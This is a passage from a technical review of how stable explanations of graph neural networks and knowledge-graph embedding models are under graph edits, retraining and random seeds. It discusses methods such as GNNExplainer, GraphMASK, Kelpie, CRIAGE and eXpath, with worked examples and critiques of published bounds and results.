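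The term $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert$ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. The other terms are the sizes of the network's weight matrices, where $W_{fc}$ is the final layer's matrix and $W_a^l$ is the matrix that layer $l$ applies to the node's own vector. Because these sizes are multiplied together, the constant grows quickly with depth. With three message-passing layers, the weights alone contribute a factor of 32 if the matrices have size 2, but a factor of 1 if they have size 1. Explanations change least when the prediction is confident and correct, partly because the gradient itself is then close to zero.

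This bound doesn't cover edits to edges. The proof drops the neighbours' contribution on the grounds that rewiring is rare, so for an edit that changes only an edge, the right-hand side is zero, which would mean the gradient cannot change. But in a one-layer network whose weights are all 1, the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(x_u+\sum_v x_v)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and the sum runs over the neighbours' features. If the total is 0 and an edit adds an edge to a node with a feature of 2, this factor rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

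GraphMASK trains a small network to decide, at each layer, whether it can replace an edge's message with a fixed learned vector without affecting the prediction. Its bound is

$$\lVert z'-z\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert q'-q\rVert$$

Here $z$ is an edge's score at one layer and $q$ contains the vectors of the two nodes it connects. The constant is the product of the sizes of the small network's two weight matrices and factors for its activation function and normalisation step. The proof treats the normalisation as fixed after training, though layer normalisation usually recalculates it for each input. The bound covers edits to edges, because they change $q$, but it doesn't limit how far $q$ moves, which depends on the graph neural network itself. It also applies to the score rather than the decision to keep the edge, so an edge scoring just above the cut-off can still drop out of the explanation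 after a tiny change.

The third bound is for GraphLIME, and its proof has a gap. It limits the change in a feature's weight to

$$\lvert\beta_k'-\beta_k\rvert\le\gamma\cdot\mathrm{tr}\bigl((\mathbf e^{\top}W^{-1}\mathbf e)\,I-I\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf e$ is a vector of ones, $W$ records how the noise changes the similarity between each pair of nodes, and $\gamma$ depends on the original graph and the model's outputs but not on the noise. The proof requires $W$ to be positive definite, and Agarwal and colleagues check this for only one vector. With two nodes, $W$ has ones on its diagonal and some number $c$ elsewhere, and $\mathbf e^{\top}W^{-1}\mathbf e$ equals $2/(1+c)$. If the noise happens to bring the two nodes' features closer together, $c$ is greater than 1 and the bound becomes negative, which no size of change can satisfy. The analysis also leaves out the penalty that makes GraphLIME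 choose between near-duplicate features, although that choice is a likely source of sudden changes.

On a graph of German bank customers, Agarwal and colleagues found no violations of the three bounds. GraphLIME's bound may therefore be a fair guide in typical cases, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What nine datasets showed

They then measured instability on nine datasets: three graphs of people with credit or bail records, four citation networks, a larger academic graph and a set of molecules. Each explanation consisted of the top 25% of edges or features. Instability is the average difference between the explanations before and after the noise. When the explanations are sets of edges, this difference is the share of edges that appear in only one of the two sets.

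Two random selections of a quarter of the edges disagree on $2\times0.25\times0.75$, or 37.5%, of all edges, which is the chance level. The table shows instability on three of the graphs, and its last column shows unfaithfulness on the citation graph. Unfaithfulness is the average change in the predicted probabilities when the network receives only what the explanation kept.

| Explainer | German credit | Credit default | Citations | Citations, unfaithfulness |
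|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.377 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.367 | 0.364 | 0.381 | 0.338 |
| Gradient | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.359 | 0.528 |
| GraphLIME | 0.096 | 0.225 | 0.374 | 0.260 |
| GraphMASK | 0.270 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

On six of the eight node-classification datasets, GNNExplainer's explanations before and after the noise were about as similar as two random selections of edges. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not report how much its explanations differ between two runs on the same graph, so the noise may have caused little of the difference.

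GraphMASK was the most stable method on the citation graph but also the least faithful, even less faithful than picking edges at random. A user who chose an explainer by stability alone would have picked a method that consistently kept the wrong edges.

The averages across datasets are hard to interpret because they mix scores on different scales. Agarwal and colleagues report that GraphLIME and PGMExplainer, which both fit a simpler model around the prediction, were 55% better on instability than the other methods. But GraphMASK scored 0.60 on Cora and 0.74 on PubMed, two smaller citation networks. Two selections of a quarter of the edges each can disagree on at most half of all edges, so the scores for those two graphs must follow a different scale from the rest.

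One test used link prediction, the usual task on knowledge graphs. The network predicted missing citations in Cora, and GNNExplainer had an instability of 0.376, compared with 0.375 for random features and 0.310 for the gradient. Cora is much simpler than a knowledge graph, though, because all its links are citations.

### Random edges and repeated runs

*GNNX-BENCH* tests edge edits separately from feature noise. It adds random new edges to a graph, a few at a time, and uses Jaccard similarity to compare the top-scoring edges before and after. The graphs are small, averaging 16 edges in AIDS, a set of molecules tested against HIV, and 97 in IMDB-B, a set of actor networks, so one added edge increases the average edge count by about 6% in AIDS and 1% in IMDB-B.

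The most stable explainers were PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which looks for edges whose effect on the prediction withstands noise. TAGExplainer came next, and CF² and GNNExplainer were last. The top three train once and then apply a fixed function to each graph, while CF² and GNNExplainer optimise a new explanation every time. According to the benchmark, these two are less stable because they can't generalise to graphs they haven't seen.

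Some of the gap probably comes from randomness in GNNExplainer's search rather than from the edits. A trained explainer is the same function before and after an edit, but GNNExplainer searches again each time and can reach a different explanation even when the graph is unchanged. Its explanations from different seeds agreed poorly on IMDB-B, as described earlier, and had a Jaccard similarity of 0.28 on a set of proteins and 0.80 on AIDS. RCExplainer's similarity was between 0.70 and 0.97 when it was retrained from different seeds, but the edit test doesn't include that variation because it uses the same trained explainer on both graphs.

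All the explainers did worse on IMDB-B than on AIDS. *GNNX-BENCH* attributes poor stability on dense graphs to the larger number of possible explanations, and chance overlap accounts for part of the difference. In a graph with 16 edges, two random lists of ten edges share about six, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.45. In a graph with 97 edges, they share about one, a similarity of about 0.05. A score of 0.80 on AIDS is therefore less impressive than it looks. A local neighbourhood in a large knowledge graph can contain thousands of triples, so the chance level there would be close to zero.

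The explanations could change a great deal between seeds while their quality stayed the same. The benchmark measures quality by sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the explanation alone leads the network to the same prediction. GNNExplainer's sufficiency hardly varied across runs that disagreed on most of their edges, so many predictions must have several good explanations. A retraining experiment supports this. When *GNNX-BENCH* removed the explanations from the graphs and trained a new network on the rest, the new network often predicted about as well as the original. The evidence in these datasets is redundant, like the two routes in the Drug A graph, so an explainer that returns only one set of edges gives just one of several good explanations.

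The result was less clear after edits. With ten-edge explanations, sufficiency mostly fell as noise increased on AIDS and the Mutagenicity molecules, while on the proteins and IMDB-B it held up for some explainers and dropped for others. So some edits replace a good explanation with another good one, and others replace it with a worse one. These cases can't be distinguished by Jaccard score alone, which is a good reason to report sufficiency too.

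The benchmark's results for counterfactual explainers look far more stable, with Jaccard similarities of 0.96 to 0.98 between RCExplainer runs on Mutagenicity. Almost all of this apparent stability comes from edges that neither run changed, because the scores compare whole graphs after the counterfactual change and RCExplainer usually changes a single edge. If two runs each delete a different edge from a graph with 31 edges, the resulting graphs still share 29 of the 31, for a similarity of 0.94.

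### The worst small edit

Random edits rarely hit the most sensitive part of a graph. Two 2024 studies, one by Li, Pang and colleagues and the other by Li, Geisler and colleagues, looked for the small edits that change an explanation most. Li, Pang and colleagues give the example of a model that flags a malicious user in a social network. If that user links to a few ordinary accounts, the model may still flag the right person, but the explanation now points to the ordinary accounts and suggests that they are malicious too.

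Their constraints amount to a definition of worst-case instability. If $E_S$ is the original explanation and $\tilde E_S$ the explanation of the edited graph $\tilde G$, it is the largest possible share of the original explanation that disappears:

$$I_\xi(G)=\max_{\tilde G}\frac{\lvert E_S\setminus\tilde E_S\rvert}{\lvert E_S\rvert}$$

The maximum covers only edited graphs that meet four conditions:

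- At most $\xi$ edges differ from the original graph.
- The network still makes the same, correct prediction.
- Every edge of the original explanation is still in the graph.
- The number of neighbours per node follows nearly the same distribution as before, according to a statistical test.

The third condition rules out the trivial case in which the edit deletes the explanation.

The published figures in the table are the average share of the original explanation that disappeared under the worst edits the researchers found, over 40 cases per dataset. For the molecules, two edges were changed and explanations had ten edges. For the other dataset, a network of products that Amazon customers buy together, ten edges were changed and explanations had 25. GSAT is a network that scores edges itself as part of making a prediction.

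| Explainer | Molecules, random edits | Molecules, worst found | Products, random edits | Products, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 64.8% | 21.1% | 42.2% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 7.7% | 36.1% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 69.9% | 11.9% | 31.9% |

With GSAT, two well-chosen edits to a molecule replaced seven of the ten edges in the average explanation, while two random edits replaced between two and three. This gap is the best evidence that the instability isn't just noise from the explainer, because the same noise would affect the results for both kinds of edit. PGExplainer's 45% for random edits to molecules is high enough to suggest that noise plays a large part there.

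An exact explainer can also score badly on this definition. Take the two protein triples as the explanation for Drug A, and suppose the larger graph already contains the triple (Protein Q, drives, Disease D). If a curator adds (Drug A, inhibits, Protein Q), completing a route of strength 0.9, the two Protein Q triples become the most important. The edit has size one, the prediction is the same, and both of the original triples are still in the graph. Worst-case instability is 100%, even though the explanation should change.

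Li, Pang and colleagues also ran other kinds of explainers on the graphs they had edited to target mask-based explainers. On the molecules, a gradient method lost 53.5% of its original explanation, compared with 17.7% after random edits. GraphSVX, which estimates Shapley values, lost 34.5%, compared with 14.9%. Neither method learns a mask, so a weakness in mask optimisation can't account for these changes. The edits presumably altered, at least in part, how the network itself used the graph, and a faithful explanation would have had to reflect that.

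Li, Geisler and colleagues measured how much edits damaged PGExplainer's explanations on seven artificial graphs, where planted patterns determine each node's class. They scored each explanation by its Jaccard similarity to the planted pattern. Their definition limits the number of edits and requires the prediction to stay the same, but it lets an edit remove part of the original explanation.

On a graph with 299 nodes and 970 edges, an average of 5.6 edits lowered the explanations' accuracy from 0.64 to 0.38. Across all seven graphs, an average of 3.3 to 7.0 edits lowered it by 0.09 to 0.27. At most 0.2% of the nodes changed class, but the probability of the predicted class moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so a stricter check on the model's scores would reject many of the edits.

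Fifteen random edits lowered accuracy by at most 0.002 on six of the graphs. This comparison understates the harm random edits can do, because the two-layer network used only information within two steps of each node. On a graph with hundreds of nodes, most random edits would have been too far from a given node to affect its prediction. On the smallest graph, which had 59 nodes, random edits lowered accuracy by 0.04.

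The same experiment shows that cosine similarity can be misleading. On the graph with 299 nodes, the explanations before and after the worst-case edits had a cosine similarity of 0.975, which suggests near-perfect stability, but accuracy had fallen by two-fifths. On the smallest graph, random edits lowered the similarity more than worst-case edits did (to 0.80, against 0.92) but reduced accuracy much less.

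How often edits like these would occur in a knowledge graph depends on who can edit it. A scheduled release of a drug database is closer to the random edits, though its changes cluster around whatever biologists are studying. Anyone can edit Wikidata, so someone could deliberately try to steer an explanation there. The percentages don't carry over to knowledge graphs. An editor can choose the relation for every new link, which gives them more ways to disturb an explanation, but restrictions on which entities a relation can connect exclude many of these.

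### Explaining an explanation again

Some explanations change even when nobody edits the graph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies self-interpretable networks such as GSAT, which first give every edge a score between 0 and 1 and then make their prediction from the graph weighted by those scores. Feeding the weighted graph back into the same network produces a second set of scores, which often differs from the first. The paper calls this self-inconsistency and measures it as a distance between the two sets, such as the average absolute difference.

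They compared the two passes for four such networks on artificial graphs with a planted pattern. The pattern's edges mostly kept their scores. The changes were concentrated in some of the edges that were irrelevant to the right answer.

Message passing is the direct reason that a change to one triple can alter the score of another. The network computes an edge's score from the vectors of its two end nodes, and each node's vector depends on messages from that node's neighbours. Suppose the first pass gives (Drug A, resembles, Drug B) a score of 0.5. In the second pass, Drug B's message reaches Drug A at half strength. This changes Drug A's vector, which can change the score of (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P) even though nothing about the protein is different. Deleting or adding a neighbouring triple would affect the score in the same way.

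This doesn't explain why some edges keep their scores. Tai and colleagues propose that training leaves each edge in one of three states. Some edges have a positive signal and reliably score high, some have a negative signal and reliably score low, and the rest have no signal of their own, so that their surroundings determine their scores. Self-interpretable networks also have a penalty that keeps explanations short, which works like a budget $K$ for the total score. The budget holds with a probability of at least $q$ if

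$$n_+s_+ + n_-s_- + n_0\left(s_0+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\right)\le K$$

where $n_+$, $n_-$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of edges with a positive signal, a negative signal and no signal, and $s_+$, $s_-$ and $s_0$ are their average scores. A tighter budget should first push unimportant edges towards lower scores, and then start to take the signal away from important ones.

The formula is too loose to support more than that general picture. If edges without a signal average 0.5 and $q$ is 0.9, the last bracket equals 2, although no edge can score more than 1. The condition then requires a bigger budget than those edges could use.

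The evidence comes from varying the penalty for one of the networks, SMGNN. For each edge, Tai and colleagues compared the change in its score between the passes with the average change in the scores of neighbouring edges. Under a weak penalty, these changes correlated more closely for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the correlation for important edges rose, and at the strongest setting it could exceed the correlation for unimportant edges. Accuracy fell over the same range, from about 95–97% to 81%. The correlations fit the hypothesis, but neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores would tend to move together under most theories of the cause.

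Their correction, Self-Denoising, marks down edges whose scores change. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde m=\max\Bigl(0,\ \bigl(1-\eta\,\lvert m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}\rvert\bigr)\,m^{(1)}\Bigr)$$

Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while an important one scores 0.7 both times. With $\eta=1$, the irrelevant edge drops to 0.4 and the important one stays at 0.7. Any $\eta$ above 0.25 would rank them correctly. But as $\eta$ increases, the corrected weights differ more from those behind the prediction, and the prediction may change if the network uses the corrected weights.

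The method needs no training and uses only one extra pass through the network, which increased computation by about 4–6%. It consistently improved explanations across the networks and benchmark datasets Tai and colleagues tried.

The correction could go wrong where a fact's importance really depends on its neighbours. In the Drug A graph, the protein route has a Shapley value of 0.6 when the Drug B route is present and 0.8 when it is absent. An explainer that reported exactly these values would look inconsistent if the second pass removed the Drug B route, and with $\eta=1$ the correction would lower the protein route's score from 0.6 to 0.48. Such substitutes are rare in the benchmarks' planted patterns but common in knowledge graphs.

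Self-Denoising only reweights the graph by its own explanation, so it also doesn't test stability under edits. An edge that fails even this mild test seems likely to be sensitive to nearby edits. If experiments confirm that, the second pass would be a quick way to find fragile triples without trying thousands of edits.

### Graphs with several kinds of edge

Of the graphs in these experiments, the academic graph that Agarwal and colleagues used is the closest to a knowledge graph. Its 1.9 million entities are papers, authors, institutions and fields of study, connected by four types of relation, such as an author writing a paper or one paper citing another. The network predicted which of 349 journals and conferences each paper appeared in, and it was right 37% of the time.

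The explainers were again mostly close to chance. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both had an instability of 0.375, against 0.376 for random edges. GraphMASK scored 0.323 and the gradient 0.312. PGMExplainer, which describes the dependencies around a prediction with a probabilistic model, was the most stable at 0.222. But every method, including the random ones, had an unfaithfulness of 0.001 or 0.002. Keeping only a random quarter of the edges barely changed the network's output, so the experiment can't show whether any of these explanations were good.

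The network was also a GraphSAGE model, which in its standard form applies the same weights to every neighbour regardless of the relation. Such a model gives the same output if a curator relabels *drives* as *associated with*. Neither the two random-edit studies nor the worst-case studies relabelled a triple, so there is no measurement of how explanations respond to relabelling, one of the most common corrections in a knowledge graph.

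In a network like TxGNN, relabelling one triple changes the weight of many others. Suppose four proteins drive Disease D and nine are associated with it, and a curator moves Protein P from the first group to the second. Protein P's share of the average for its relation falls from a quarter to a tenth, and its message now passes through a different matrix. The shares of the other three *drives* proteins rise from a quarter to a third each, and those of the nine *associated with* proteins fall from a ninth to a tenth, so all thirteen attributions may need to change.

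Of the three bounds, GraphMASK's is the easiest to extend to this case because it only requires the scores to depend smoothly on the network's internal vectors. TxGNN's explainer is adapted from GraphMASK, so a version of the bound should apply to it. To get a useful numerical bound, we would also need to limit how far those vectors move when a triple's relation changes, which depends on how different the two relations' matrices are.

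## Edits to the training graph of an embedding model

An embedding model like TransE responds to an edit only after retraining, so an attribution for it describes what the model would predict if a given fact had not been in the training data. Explainers estimate this with shortcuts, which can respond differently to the same edit. Explanations also vary with the random seed.

### Necessary and sufficient explanations

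Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training triples whose removal makes the retrained model give a different top answer. A sufficient explanation is a set of triples that is enough to produce the prediction. If $R_G$ is the rank of the predicted answer after training on graph $G$, the two kinds are the smallest sets $X$ for which

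$$R_{G\setminus X} > 1 \ \text{(necessary)} \qquad\qquad R_X = 1 \ \text{(sufficient)}$$

In the Drug A graph, if either route alone keeps Disease D in first place, a necessary explanation consists of one triple from each route, such as *inhibits* and *resembles*, and a sufficient explanation consists of all the triples in one route.

Necessary and sufficient explanations respond differently to the same edit. If a curator adds a third route, the old explanation is no longer necessary, because Disease D would stay first without it, and the correct necessary explanation grows to three triples. Both old sufficient explanations remain valid. If the curator instead deletes a protein triple, the protein route is no longer sufficient, and the necessary explanation shrinks to one triple from the Drug B route. A stability score for one kind of explanation is therefore a poor guide to the stability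 of the other.

Sufficient explanations are hard to test directly because a model can't learn useful vectors from only two triples. Rossi and colleagues' explainer, Kelpie, instead copies the triples to ten random entities and checks whether the model then predicts the same answer for them. For example, if adding (Xi Jinping, president of, USA) makes the model predict that Xi is American, then (Barack Obama, president of, USA) helps explain why it predicted that Obama is American.

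Lonardi and colleagues point out that this substitute breaks up paths. If a model predicts (Paris, city in, Europe), the natural explanation is the path from Paris through Île-de-France and France to Europe. Kelpie can return only the first triple on that path, because the others don't mention Paris. The ten entities are also less than 0.1% of those in a typical benchmark, so a different ten might lead to a different explanation.

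### How CRIAGE estimates the effect of a removal

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, which searches for the one triple whose absence from training would change the prediction's score most. It only compares triples with the same object as the prediction. For (Drug A, treats, Disease D), the candidates are (Protein P, drives, Disease D) and (Drug B, treats, Disease D).

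To avoid retraining, CRIAGE assumes that removing such a triple moves only the vector of Disease D. It then uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how far that vector would move. The estimated fall in the score is

$$\Delta \approx (1-\varphi)\,\mathbf z^{\top}\bigl(H_o-\varphi(1-\varphi)\,\mathbf z'\mathbf z'^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}\mathbf z'$$

Here $\mathbf z$ combines the subject and relation vectors of the prediction, $\mathbf z'$ combines those of the removed triple, and $\varphi$ is the probability the model gives the removed triple. $H_o$ is the curvature of the loss around the object's vector, which depends on how strongly the object's triples constrain that vector.

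Pezeshkpour and colleagues print a plus sign inside the bracket, which is correct for adding a triple. For removing one, the sign should be minus, because $H_o$ already includes that triple's curvature. The error is negligible for an entity with hundreds of triples, but if one triple accounts for half of the curvature in its direction, the printed formula gives only a third of the correct estimate. Deletions make the error worse because they leave an entity with fewer triples to constrain its vector.

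The estimates were checked by removing a prediction's neighbouring triples one at a time and retraining the model each time. Averaged over ten predictions, the rank correlation between the triples' estimated and true importance was 0.94 on one graph and 0.99 on another. Those graphs had only 14 and 104 entities, and the vectors had ten dimensions. The estimates may be less accurate on graphs with thousands of entities.

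CRIAGE also poorly predicts what happens after a further edit, because it evaluates one removal at a time and so underestimates redundant support. It can't return (Drug A, resembles, Drug B), however much the model depends on that triple.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used these influence estimates to look for errors. They added one false triple next to each of 100 true ones, retrained the model, and picked the neighbour with the least estimated influence. This was the false triple 42% or 55% of the time, depending on how they made it, compared with about 20% for a random choice. Removing an error of this kind should therefore often leave an explanation unchanged, though real errors are usually more plausible than random triples and so may have more influence.

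### How Kelpie relearns one entity

Kelpie does some actual retraining, but only of one vector. To find a necessary explanation for (Drug A, treats, Disease D), it takes four steps:

1. Collect the triples about Drug A, and keep the 20 whose other entity is closest to Disease D in the graph.
2. For a candidate set $X$, add two copies of Drug A to the trained model. One learns its vector from all of Drug A's triples and the other from all of them except $X$. Every other vector stays fixed.
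3. Compare the rank of Disease D for the two copies. The difference is the relevance of $X$.
4. Try single triples first, then sets of two, three and four. Return the first set that costs Disease D at least five places, or the best set found if none does.

Kelpie can therefore detect that *inhibits* and *resembles* matter together when neither matters alone. Using a complete copy as the baseline instead of the original Drug A also removes some of the noise from relearning. Some noise remains because both copies start from random vectors.

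The search is also partly random. After each candidate that fails, Kelpie divides its relevance by the highest so far for sets of that size. If the ratio is $\rho$, Kelpie stops trying sets of that size with probability $1-\rho$. Suppose it tries four pairs with relevances of 4, 3, 2 and 6, in that order, and only the last would pass. It always continues after the first pair, continues after the second with probability 0.75, and continues after the third with probability 0.5. It therefore reaches the fourth pair only 37.5% of the time, and otherwise moves on to sets of three. The explanation can therefore differ between two runs on the same model, or between runs before and after an irrelevant edit.

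Holding the other vectors fixed can also distort Kelpie's estimate of a triple's importance. Protein P's vector was trained partly on (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P), so it still reflects that triple when Kelpie leaves the triple out, which can make the triple look less important than it is. Kelpie can also make a triple look too important, because full retraining would let all the other vectors adjust and perhaps preserve the prediction.

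An edit can also change which triples Kelpie considers. If a curator links one of Drug A's neighbours to Disease D, the triple connecting Drug A to that neighbour may enter the top 20 and push out another, even if the new link has nothing to do with treatment. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024), in *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering*, criticise Kelpie's filter because it can discard valid evidence. Their version accounts for the types of the entities on a path. In their example about Obama's nationality, Honolulu and Obamacare are both one step from the United States, but Honolulu counts as closer because its type is more similar to that of the United States.

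### Explanations from rules

The AnyBURL explainer in *Adversarial explanations for knowledge graph embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) learns logical rules from the training graph and finds those that would lead to the same prediction as the embedding model, without inspecting the model. One rule might be that a drug treats a disease if it resembles another drug that treats that disease. A rule's confidence is the share of the cases it covers in which its conclusion is true. The explainer returns one triple from the explanation whose rule has the highest confidence.

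Betz and colleagues found that removing or altering these triples harmed predictions about as much as attacks that used the model's vectors and loss. Embedding models therefore seem to learn patterns that simple rules can partly capture. But the explainer uses only the graph, so it can't distinguish two models that learned different things from the same graph. For the same reason, its explanations don't change with the embedding model's random seed, which is a limited kind of stability. They can still vary somewhat between runs, because AnyBURL samples paths to learn its rules.

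Rules make an explanation sensitive to distant edits. Suppose the protein rule is right in 61 of 100 cases and the Drug B rule in 60 of 100. A curator then adds triples about other drugs that create three new cases in which the protein rule is wrong. Its confidence falls to 61/103, or 0.59, which is below the Drug B rule's 0.60, so the explanation for Drug A switches to the Drug B rule. No triple about Drug A has changed, and the basis for the model's prediction may be the same as before.

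Sun, Shi and Tong (2025), in *eXpath*, reduce this risk by combining many rules. Their explainer collects paths of up to three triples between the subject and the object, groups them by their sequence of relations, and turns each sequence into a rule. It uses relearned copies like Kelpie's to filter out irrelevant paths, but compares scores, because a copy can overfit and rank the right answer first whatever triples are missing. A triple's final score is

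$$CD(e)=1-\prod_{\varphi}\bigl(1-c_\varphi\,w_{e,\varphi}\bigr)$$

where $c_\varphi$ is the confidence of rule $\varphi$, reduced if the rule has few correct cases, and $w_{e,\varphi}$ is the importance of triple $e$ within that rule. A small change in one rule's confidence now usually makes only a small difference to the total.

Abrupt changes are still possible, because eXpath drops any rule that accounts for less than 1% of the known triples with the predicted relation. Suppose the graph has 1,000 *treats* triples and a rule correctly predicts ten of them, with one mistake. The rule just qualifies and has an adjusted confidence of 0.45. If a curator adds one *treats* triple about an unrelated drug, the rule's share falls just below 1% and its whole contribution disappears, which a gradual penalty would avoid.

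### What happens after removing an explanation

If an explanation is necessary, removing it and retraining the model should change the prediction. Lonardi and colleagues tested this with ComplEx, an embedding model whose vectors contain complex numbers, on FB15k-237, an extract of Freebase. They chose 50 test triples that the model ranked first and used several explainers to generate necessary explanations for them. They then removed all 50 explanations produced by one explainer at once and retrained the model.

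Most predictions stayed in first place after their explanations were removed, 72% with Kelpie's explanations and 96% with CRIAGE's. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 triples and averaged five runs. The table compares the two sets of results for ComplEx on FB15k-237. Data Poisoning moves the subject's vector in the direction that makes the prediction worse, then picks the triples whose scores worsen most.

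| Explainer | Most triples allowed | First places lost, Lonardi and colleagues | First places lost, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 4 | 28% | 58.1% |
| Kelpie | 1 | 22% | 39.5% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 20% | 31.5% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 14% | 29.0% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 4% | 10.5% |

The explainers rank in the same order in both tests, which is good evidence that they differ in quality. But Sun and colleagues report figures 1.6 to 2.6 times higher. They used different triples and counted predictions of the subject as well as the object, so the percentages mean little outside the test that produced them.

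Kelpie's results also show that its estimates can be far from the results of full retraining. It normally accepts a set only if it estimates a fall of at least five places, but the average fall in the test by Lonardi and colleagues was 0.58. Its explanations averaged 3.92 triples, so at least 46 of the 50 had the maximum of four. Kelpie probably returned some of these because no set had reached the threshold.

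Similar averages can hide very different results. CRIAGE's explanations lowered predictions by 0.14 places on average, and the AnyBURL explainer's lowered them by 0.16. But the published figures imply that CRIAGE affected only two predictions, dropping one to seventh, while the AnyBURL explainer affected seven and dropped none below third. For this reason, Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, along with the length of the explanations.

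So many predictions survived partly because they had redundant support. FB15k-237 has about 19 training triples per entity, while WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, has about two. When Sun and colleagues removed the single triples chosen by the AnyBURL explainer, ComplEx lost 76.4% of its first-place rankings on WN18RR, compared with 29.0% on FB15k-237.

One example comes from FB15k, an older version of the graph that contains many inverse relations. ComplEx predicted that Jonathan Pryce acts in *At World's End*, the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. Kelpie, limited to one triple, selected the one stating that *Dead Man's Chest* has *At World's End* as its sequel. The AnyBURL explainer selected the inverse, that *At World's End* has *Dead Man's Chest* as its prequel. Removing either one left the other in the graph, and the prediction didn't change. The top-1 overlap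 between the two explanations is zero, even though they state the same fact. The four triples that eXpath selected included both forms of Pryce's link to the first film, and removing them pushed the prediction far down the ranking.

Both tests also lack a control in which the model is retrained on the unchanged graph. They use only predictions that the original model got right, and a second model trained on the same graph would get some of them wrong. If it lost 10% of the first places, every explainer would appear to have caused that 10% loss. Averaging over five runs, as Sun and colleagues did, makes the estimate less variable but doesn't remove this bias. The results for CRIAGE suggest that the bias was small in the test by Lonardi and colleagues, because only two first places were lost when the model was retrained after CRIAGE's removals. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of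 the 14 lost after Kelpie's removals.

### Whether different tests agree

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use tests that need less. In *An Empirical Study of the Consistency between Protocols for Evaluating Explanations*, Barile, d'Amato and colleagues compared retraining with two such tests, recall and support. They used CrossE and a variant called SemanticCrossE, which explain a prediction with a path of one or two triples and accept the path only if a similar one connects similar entities. Recall is the share of predictions that get an explanation, and support counts the similar cases behind the explanations.

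Across three embedding models and two graphs, the number of supporting cases had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of predictions that lost first place after retraining. For recall, the correlation was 0.52. Barile and colleagues conclude that the tests are consistent overall. But the correlation for the number of supporting cases was 0.98 for ConvE, −0.95 for TransE, and close to zero on one of the graphs.

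Even the positive correlations don't show that the tests would rank the same explainer best, because most of the variation in the results is between models and graphs. Each of the six combinations of model and graph has only three versions of the explainer to compare. Support and retraining rank the same version best in two of the six combinations, as many as expected by chance.

The result for ConvE on the graph YAGO4-20 is especially hard to interpret. CrossE explained only about 0.1% of 16,655 predictions, but the retraining test recorded a loss of 64.7% of first places. If that figure covers all the predictions, the retraining itself must have caused most of the loss, because so few explanations were removed. If it covers only the predictions with explanations, it is based on about 17 cases. A model retrained on the full graph would have helped to settle the question.

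### Two training runs on the same graph

To measure how much results can change by chance alone, Méroué and colleagues trained seven link-prediction models on three benchmark graphs, with five random seeds each. On FB15k-237, accuracy hardly varied between runs. It is usually measured by the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, and the standard deviation of this score was at most 0.002 for every model they could train on that graph.

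The individual predictions varied much more. On FB15k-237, two runs of RotatE, an embedding model that treats a relation as a rotation, shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and just 54 of 40,932 questions got the same ten answers in every run. For most models and graphs, two runs gave different first answers to at least about 40% of the questions.

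This seems to conflict with the CRIAGE result, where 96% of predictions survived retraining. The results probably differ because Lonardi and colleagues chose predictions that were correct and already ranked first, while Méroué and colleagues compared all the answers, most of which were wrong. They also found that runs mostly agree on whether the correct answer is in the top ten. Seed variation is therefore likely to be worse for uncertain predictions, including many of the new ones that drug researchers want explained.

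TransE was much more stable. Its runs shared nearly eight of their top ten answers on average and gave the same first answer at least 80% of the time. It was as accurate as ComplEx on FB15k-237, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.315 for both, but much less accurate on WN18RR, at 0.194 compared with 0.435. Sun and colleagues, however, call TransE fragile because its ranks fluctuate even when nothing is removed. Both findings could be right, since they trained the model differently and tracked whether particular correct answers stayed in first place.

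Méroué and colleagues then varied four sources of chance one at a time: the starting vectors, the order of the training triples, the random false triples that the model learns to reject, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training. Each one alone caused about as much instability as all four together. Changing only the type of graphics processor, with all the seeds fixed, had an effect of similar size. Moving training to a different cloud server could therefore change the model's predictions even with the same triples and seeds.

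The least accurate settings for each model tended to give unstable results, but the most accurate settings were no more consistent than those with middling accuracy. Choosing a model by its accuracy therefore doesn't ensure stable results.

Voting helped somewhat. The team grouped 25 runs of each model into five sets of five and combined the rankings within each set. The combined rankings agreed with each other more than single runs did, for every model, but they still differed, and each one took five training runs. (Some voting schemes come with a proof that a small edit can't change the result, but these had no such guarantee.)

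These measurements cover predictions, but chance can affect explanations in at least two further ways. Two runs may agree on Disease D but rely on different triples. The explainer may also use parts of the model that vary more between runs than its predictions do. For example, CrossE and KGEPrisma both look for entities with similar vectors, and on FB15k-237 two runs of the embedding model DistMult agreed on only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours.

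### Separating an edit from a change of seed

Lonardi et al., Sun et al. and Barile et al. all edit the graph to see whether the prediction changes. None of them reruns the explainer on the edited graph and compares the two explanations, so their experiments don't directly measure how stable explanations are under edits. Such a measurement would need to separate the effect of the edit from variation between random seeds.

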